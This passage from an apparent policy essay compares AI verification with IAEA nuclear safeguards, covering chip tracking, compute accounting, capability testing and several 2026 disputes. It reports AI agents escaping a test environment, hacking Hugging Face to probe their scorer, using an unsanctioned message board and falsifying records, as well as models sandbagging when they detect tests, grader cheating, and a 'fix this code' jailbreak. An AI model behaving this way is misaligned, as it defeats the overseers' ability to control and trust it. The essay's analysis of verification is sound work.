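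The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a real chip. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China and had deceived inspectors with dummies. According to the indictment, as described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working servers to stand in for equipment that had already left. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read serial numbers would have recorded the missing servers as present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and looking for signs of label tampering. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which nobody yet does to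 enforce export controls.

An inspector could also use a chip's response time to help verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip uses a secret key to answer, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and think it could be working in about a year, although it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

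### The chips nobody declared

These methods test whether a declaration is correct. As with Iraq's secret programme, it is harder to find what the declaration leaves out.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has estimated that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public sources to identify sites that hold 15 per cent of them, or about three million. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and informants could find more. But a register started today would begin incomplete, and its keepers would have to reconstruct years of sales.

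Satellites can help detect the largest sites, because a big data centre needs cooling equipment that is easy to see from above. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 1,000 missing chips in the example would need about a tenth of that power and could fit into an ordinary-looking building.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of chips into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored sites, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips will become impossible first if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. They are confident in the other two tasks partly because they judge that, in the worst case, governments could shut down monitored sites and halt chip production. Both steps are technically possible,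 but Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside whether any government would agree to them.

### What did the chips compute?

An inspector who has found every chip still doesn't know what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research institute RAND, breaks this problem down using a framework adapted from the IAEA. For declared work, an inspector has to confirm that the models and their outputs came from the process the developer described, and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the inspector has to confirm that known data centres did no other work and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever of these four checks is weakest, so strengthening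 only the other three achieves little.

The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation without help from the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | The inspector has to trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
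| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted reads the traffic between chips and compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate how much computing took place, and the declared work must add up to it | Small jobs fit inside the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | It depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
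| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The sensor layer closely resembles nuclear accounting. While training a model, the developer saves copies of it at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the first saved copy with the same data, and checks that the result matches the next copy. This confirms that the declared training took place. The inspector then adds up the computing that all the declared jobs required and compares it with the sensors' total, where any excess is unaccounted for.

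How useful this is depends on the margin of error, as at a large reprocessing plant. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the sensors can estimate its total computing to within 5 per cent. The work of 5,000 chips could then go undetected. Baker and colleagues want to detect large-scale AI work, which for them includes thousands of chips running for several months, so the sensors in this example could miss such a project. Nobody has yet established what the real margin would be if a developer tried to deceive the sensors.

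The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, because whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. The three technical layers could give much firmer answers, but Baker and colleagues expect them to remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress. Encouragingly, they found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but a plausible design is still far from a device that has withstood a hostile government's attempts to fool it.

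In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to working. The ones available now include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection. Those that a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them, a total of five and a half to eight years.

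Some of the methods that already work have been tested only on people with no reason to cheat. Software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic study of how well it performs when somebody disguises the work. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. One analysis that Ansari cites divides the training of BLOOM, an older language model, into 58 such jobs.

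Ansari does not think the hardware has to be unbreakable. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing it to thousands, one at a time, would be very expensive and would leave traces. The IAEA's metal seals work on a similar principle. The analogy fails if a state plants a weakness at the factory, because every chip in the production run would have the same invisible flaw.

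Some AI work may need too few chips for any of these methods to catch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on how chips are used cover only monitored chips. The owners of a small secret data centre could use it both to develop better training methods and to apply them. Such research resembles the warhead design work that nuclear safeguards largely miss.

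### Which of the IAEA's tools transfer?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. Krawec, who once worked at the IAEA according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Christina Krawec*, considered how technically difficult each tool would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year. She discusses three of the tools at length and gives them different grades.

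The IAEA's Open Source Information System, which she graded high, is a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software gathers and labels new items twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each one. Researchers could build a public version for AI without permission from any government or company.

Voluntary reporting was graded medium. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add the results of attempts to misuse the model or the amount of computing they used, but each company would still decide what to leave out.

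The itemised inventory of a site got a low grade, even though a list of chips is no harder to write than a list of plutonium cans and is probably easier. Krawec's reason is that an inventory requires a body with the power to demand it and the standing to keep it confidential, and no such body exists for AI.

Many of the agency's other tools measure nuclear material directly and have no obvious counterpart in AI. For example, inspectors use swipe sampling to collect particles that nuclear work leaves on surfaces. Training a model leaves no such particles in a data centre, and the model's owner can delete the files.

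The grades measure how easily people could adopt a tool, not how well it would detect cheating. A database of public information would not have exposed Iraq's programme before 1991, and a company with something to hide can leave it out of a voluntary report. The inventory has the lowest grade of the three, but it is the only one that would make sampling possible. Krawec recommends using all three kinds of information together, as the IAEA does, so that comparing them could expose a false statement in any one.

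### Why a test gives a lower bound

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. If a model completes a task without cheating, the claim that it cannot do that task is false. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have failed by chance, or the testers may not have brought out its best performance. Evaluations can therefore establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Luck is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would do that about 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual standard the testers cannot rule out a rate of up to about 26 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they would need about 298 failures in a row. The calculation is the same as for the missing chips, because in both cases the inspector is looking for something that turns up once in a hundred tries. Even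 a 1 per cent success rate may be too high, because somebody who can run the model 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published two results in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated cyber-attack, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. Either result refutes a claim that the model cannot carry out the attack, but both are much less informative about how often it can. The first is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and the second with about 26 to 88 per cent. If both versions had the same true rate of 45 per cent, a difference of three or more successes would still appear about one time in four, so these twenty runs don't prove that the newer version is better, though it may well be.

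Repeating a test will not help if the testers have set the model up badly. Testers use prompting, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. A model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed if it can run programs, look things up and try again. The developer, a rival government and a criminal may each find a better set-up than the testers did, so an honest report would have to describe the set-up along with the score.

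Successes can also mislead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figure depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, which generally means reaching the pass mark without doing the task as intended. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the time horizon.

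The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, so the scoring rule mattered far more than any ordinary measurement error. Either extreme can be reasonable, depending on the purpose of the test. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model can replace an engineer, but someone worried about what the model might do without permission may consider getting round the rules a skill. METR did not consider the figures robust, and publishing all three was better than choosing one. But if a treaty set a limit of, say, 100 hours, it would be unclear whether this model had broken it.

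### When the model can recognise a test

Test scenarios often differ from ordinary use. They may be too tidy, mention invented companies or resemble published exercises. A model can detect these cues and respond differently, whether or not anyone intended it to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models identified tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

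Suppose that a model can complete a dangerous task half the time, but recognises a test 80 per cent of the time and always fails when it does. Its success rate under test is then 10 per cent, and the chance of ten failures in ten runs rises from about 0.1 per cent to 35 per cent. This assumes that the model has an independent chance of recognising the test in each run. If something in the test gives it away every time, the model will fail every run, and repeating the test will not reduce this systematic error.

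Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, or train it further on the task so that a hidden ability is more likely to show. Each of these methods makes a clean result more convincing, but testers still cannot measure how much ability remains hidden, so they cannot correct the score for it.

### Protections and predictions

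Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them. They call these protections "safeguards", but they are unrelated to the IAEA's safeguards. One successful attempt proves that somebody can get past the protections, but however many attempts fail, another might still succeed. An inspector can therefore test a claim that the protections "hold" only if it sets a limit, for example that a team of five specialists will fail to break them in two weeks.

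The result also applies only to the model with its protections in place. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can retrain it to remove the protections, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An inspector would have to test the model with and without its protections to know how much difference they make.

Inspectors cannot check claims about future AI systems, just as they could not measure in 2023 how Fukushima's filters would perform in 2040. Researchers can measure past trends, record forecasts to score later, and test some of the assumptions behind a forecast, such as whether a method of control that works on today's models still works on slightly larger ones. But when two experts disagree about whether a system that nobody has built will be dangerous, an inspector has no system to test.

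### Must the tester match the model?

According to Rost, a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who built the plant. But he argues that a person testing an AI model must be as capable as the model to judge what it can do. If he is right, testing will fail when models become capable enough for it to matter most.

His argument has some force, because testers have to think of the dangerous tasks, get the model's best performance and recognise success. A team without a good virologist might not notice that an answer about viruses was new and correct. Rost notes that the UK institute has already reported models completing cyber-security tasks that require more than ten years of professional experience.

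Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A mediocre chess player can tell from the results that a program beats grandmasters. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers can put a secret file on a practice network and see whether the model retrieves it, even if none of them could do so themselves. They can use software to check a mathematical proof, run a computer program to see whether it works, and hire specialists to judge what they can't test in these ways. The IAEA brought in outside experts too, when it asked centrifuge engineers to examine Iraq's aluminium tubes. Nuclear inspection also takes more than counting, since inspectors have to imagine how a government might hide a programme.

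This reply works well when the claim is that a model has an ability, but it fails when the claim is that the model lacks one, because testers would have to think of every approach the model might take and be sure that it was trying. Testers as capable as the model would still have this problem, just as an examiner who knows as much as a student still cannot tell whether the student doesn't know an answer or is pretending not to.

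Nuclear and AI inspection therefore differ less in the inspector's ability than in what is being inspected. A government may hide plutonium, swap it or lie about it, but plutonium decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, so the government cannot affect the result once inspectors have a genuine sample. A model's answers may depend on whether it detects that it is being tested, even when the testers have the right model and the developer is honest. Rost is right that testers cannot rule out abilities the way a laboratory can rule out a single separation of plutonium, although his explanation gives too much weight to whether testers can match the model's intelligence.

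### Secret weights

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the whole product, which may have cost billions of dollars to develop, so developers and governments have good reason to keep inspectors away from the weights. Nuclear inspections carry less of this risk, because an inspector can measure a can of plutonium or tour an enrichment plant without gaining possession of either.

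AI inspectors could not use one of the IAEA's best ways of winning trust, the shared testing it arranged at Fukushima. Sending a model's weights to ten laboratories would create ten more places from which somebody could steal them. The laboratories could instead send questions to the model over the internet, but then they would have to trust the developer to connect them to the right model, and they could not retrain it to look for hidden abilities.

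Engineers have proposed ways round this. A developer can give the inspector a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters a single number. Like a seal, it shows whether the file is still the one the inspector tested, without revealing what is in it. The tests themselves could run on a small group of computers that both sides have examined and that releases only the results. Baker and colleagues list building such trusted clusters as an unsolved problem. These arrangements would protect the weights, but the inspector would depend on the hardware and need some assurance that its manufacturer had not favoured one side.

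### How soon does a finding expire?

A finding about an AI model covers only one version with one set of tools, so it can go out of date in a way that a measurement of sealed plutonium does not. Ansari reports that retraining a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original, and that letting a model work longer on each answer can make it more capable without retraining. Someone could therefore make last month's finding obsolete without buying chips or building anything a satellite could see. An inspectorate that wanted 298 clean runs on each dangerous task would have to repeat them for every significant update.

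Findings that a model lacks a capability go out of date fastest. If a model has carried out a cyber-attack, later improvements will not make that untrue, although a developer may release a version that refuses to do it. A failed test shows only that the model did not succeed with the methods people had for using it at the time.

Thresholds for computing power also go out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Ansari, the computing used to train leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold ten times higher would be overtaken about 20 months later. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to avoid catching ordinary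 models, but lower it to keep catching dangerous ones. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium has held up much better because it is based on the physics of a chain reaction.

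## Who settles disputed claims about AI now?

No international body has the right to enter AI companies the way the IAEA can enter nuclear plants. Several organisations test models or assess the research on them, but the testers mostly see what developers choose to show them.

The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government started in 2023 with £100 million. It tests leading models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Before Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round its protections, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable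 5*.

These institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need customers, but they still answer to politicians. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry and imposes export controls, so it may have to assess a product that the department wants to promote or restrict. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the department in August about CAISI's work, citing press reports that the White House had fired an AI official who used to work at Anthropic.

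Private evaluators have a different weakness because they need AI companies' permission to study unreleased systems. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But a company that dislikes its conclusions can deny it access the next time.

Government institutes also compare methods through an international network, launched in November 2024 by ten members including the European Union. The institutes have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ, much as laboratories compared measurements of the water at Fukushima. The network has no inspectors of its own, and China was not among its founders.

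### How the scientific panels handle disagreement

Two other bodies assess published research but do not test models. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Experts nominated by about thirty governments comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to include.

The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts without trying to settle them by vote or compromise. For example, its first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of advanced AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. This approach is honest and stops any government from claiming a consensus that does not exist, but it does not tell a minister which experts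 are right.

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve in a personal capacity. Under the Assembly's resolution, they are to synthesise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Like Bengio's writers, they can set out competing findings and the evidence for each. The resolution gives them no power to demand a company's records or rule on a particular claim, so neither body could have settled any of the four disputes below.

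### Promises of closer access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same that month.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

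Public reporting up to early October described these promises but no completed evaluation or audit under them. Much will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor may publish a conclusion the company dislikes. The closest precedent is an investigation that three outsiders carried out at OpenAI before either promise was made.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' cyber-security skills when its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Nobody disputed who was responsible, but outsiders had reason to doubt whether OpenAI would give a full account of what its agents had done and why.

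OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. They published a 91-page joint report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, are unusually open about the terms of their investigation. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke to nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They could not question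 the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, but they used free access to an OpenAI model, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

These terms gave OpenAI a lot of control, but the investigators could show when OpenAI used it. They state at the top of their report that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. After the first two days, OpenAI also invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

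The table compares the investigators' report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its findings. The two accounts agree on most of the facts they both cover.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July 2026 | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, at about 95% and 5% of the agents |
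| Unsolved tasks | Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 | About 30–40% are impossible by the intended method |
| Motive | Looking up solutions was "a primary driver", along with passing the grader | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |

The 198 unsolved tasks are only 22 per cent of the 898, while the people who built the test estimate that 30–40 per cent can't be solved by the intended method. The figures may differ because OpenAI's grader didn't check the method, so an agent could pass some of those tasks by another route.

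The disagreement about motive is also smaller than it first appears. Each task asked an agent to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a code as proof. Many agents had impossible tasks but worked out how to get the codes by cheating. They then came to believe the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, but acknowledges that some agents kept attacking days after they had the right code because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong, so the attack did not improve their scores.

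The investigators' version fits that sequence better, because an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. Both versions rely on the reasoning the models wrote down before acting, which may be incomplete. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

The evidence had problems that no nuclear inspector has faced. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody could read it all in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They warn that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have misled them without their noticing. Some agents had also practised falsifying their own records. The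 investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records. These were all obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications.

They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find each one in the record of the agent that had sent it. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The check makes a large omission by OpenAI unlikely for that week, but it doesn't cover other weeks.

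The most embarrassing facts lay outside those dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's admission that it missed or failed to act on several warnings. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of that finding. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the investigators had no mandate to examine the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that the list of failures is complete.

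On the three tests, the investigation resolved most of its questions about one week. OpenAI accepted the answer, but it had little to lose from a report on events it had already admitted. Decisions followed, with OpenAI locking away the main model's weights, delaying training runs and tightening the isolation of its tests. It would probably have taken many of these steps without METR and Redwood, who were not allowed to judge whether the steps were enough.

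On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have. METR had already called for independent researchers to conduct or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR and Redwood were not fully separate in this case, because Redwood's author was working under contract to METR, as Wijk and colleagues disclose in the version on METR's website.

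### Two models withdrawn for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong protections for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cyber-security. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

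The government published no evidence. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described a way around Fable's protections only verbally. The company believed that the order was based on a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. An Amazon spokesman told the Washington Examiner that Amazon does not disclose the details of its security discussions with governments (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

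Most of what the public learned about the report came from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts her findings. Fable refused when the Amazon researchers asked it to review flawed code for security problems, but it produced repairs when they asked it to fix the code. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses. Moussouris thought that defenders needed this ability and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order.

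She was well qualified, having advised the government and worked at Microsoft, but Anthropic had chosen her. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her may have made matters worse. The administration's view of her is not evidence for or against her analysis. But one expert picked by one side is easy to dismiss, which is why the IAEA sends samples to laboratories in several countries.

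The factual dispute, whether the technique gave users an ability they could not get elsewhere, was narrow enough to test. Anthropic ran the comparison, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

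If these results are right, they refute the claim that what Amazon demonstrated was unique to Fable. They don't rule out the technique unlocking something worse, just as a failed test doesn't prove inability. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, and outsiders could not fully repeat the comparison without Amazon's report.

The administration made its case to the public mostly through comments. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). He denied any link to the company's earlier quarrels with the government. On 18 June, six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Secretary. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for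 the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the people who prepared them, and the criteria for lifting it. It also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which partly supports Moussouris's warning. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new protections and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the protections whose supposed failure had led it to act. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and a published CAISI report would be much stronger evidence. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's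 Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

Only the last of the three tests was even partly met. A decision followed some technical work, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether it resulted from the evidence, the new filter or political pressure. The government never stated its claim precisely enough for an independent body to confirm or refute it.

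Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each method of bypassing a model's protections on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people could discover it. A shared scale would have given both sides the same question to answer, though it would not have made the government show its evidence. Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been directly relevant to the first point.

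### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public before launch. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The scores also depend on how much reasoning the testers allow.

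| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the effort. With OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning, Astra did much better than it did with maximum reasoning and only its notes. (The Standard score is higher with no extra reasoning than with a little, which ARC Prize does not explain.)

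According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness is the one to use for comparing companies' models because it gives each the same minimal connection, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it. OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its previous model did badly on the official version. Both positions are reasonable. The higher score is better for judging what Astra can do in practice, and the lower one is better for ranking it against a rival, unless the rival has had the same help.

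Many people compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage. The like-for-like increase was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

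Of the four disputes, this one came closest to a settlement. ARC Prize ran both its own version and the one OpenAI preferred, published the results by effort and cost, and promised to label both kinds of score on its leaderboard in future. The stakes were low, since no known law or contract depended on the number. ARC Prize refused to claim that the result showed Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, so even a perfect score would not settle whether a model has AGI.

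### An American verdict on Chinese models

CAISI also evaluates models made in China. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so their developers cannot refuse access. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it rented itself and tested the model on nine sets of problems in five fields: cyber-security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

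To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. On its scale, every 200 points of ability triple the odds of solving a given problem:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + 3^((difficulty − ability)/200))**

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a problem that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, the scoring formula gives Opus 4.6 a 75 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was roughly eight months behind the leading American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months.

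CAISI had good answers to the suspicion that it had picked problems to make DeepSeek's model look bad. It committed to the nine problem sets before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Two of the sets were not public, so developers had less chance to train on them. But outsiders cannot repeat those two tests, one of which CAISI created itself.

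The eight-month gap is also an average over very different results. In mathematics the model scored between 96 and 97 per cent, almost level with GPT-5.5. In cyber-security it scored 32 per cent against GPT-5.5's 71, and CAISI estimated the 32 from only some of the problems. CAISI weighted the fields equally, so someone who cared mostly about mathematics could fairly conclude that the gap was much smaller. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and pointed out that an independent index showed a steady gap between the countries while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

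The government's presentation of an earlier evaluation gave sceptics reason to worry. When CAISI assessed DeepSeek's models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that American AI "dominates". In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reported that the US government called the Chinese models "adversary AI". An IAEA inspector who talked like this about a member state would confirm that state's worst suspicions. The 2026 evaluation was more restrained and included a result in China's favour, that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

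In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of a part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on 20 on average. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports two cautions from the agencies: they had switched off the American models' outer protections, which ordinary users cannot do, and their overall estimate for Kimi K3 relied on a single set of problems. Involving a second government makes a careless error less likely, but Beijing has little reason to regard a close American ally as neutral.

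Chinese officials have responded much more forcefully to a different accusation, that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The foreign ministry called it a smear, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Neither statement addressed CAISI's scores, but that does not mean China accepts them, because it can reject the charge of copying without arguing about a gap of a few months.

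American politicians have not simply accepted the reassuring verdict either. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, describes Chinese models as close to the frontier and already widely used across the American economy. The committee attributes much of their apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, and warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security. A model can be eight months behind and still close to the frontier, but the two descriptions suggest different policies. The committee also found that many American businesses use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough.

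## Could the proposed AI agencies meet these conditions?

No organisation that tests AI models today can make a developer or a government show its evidence. Since 2023, people inside and outside the industry have proposed an international agency that could, usually modelled on the IAEA. They disagree about whether it should assess research, write standards, or inspect companies and data centres. Only an agency that inspects could settle a dispute in which one side is hiding the facts.

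### From a blog post to Bridgetown

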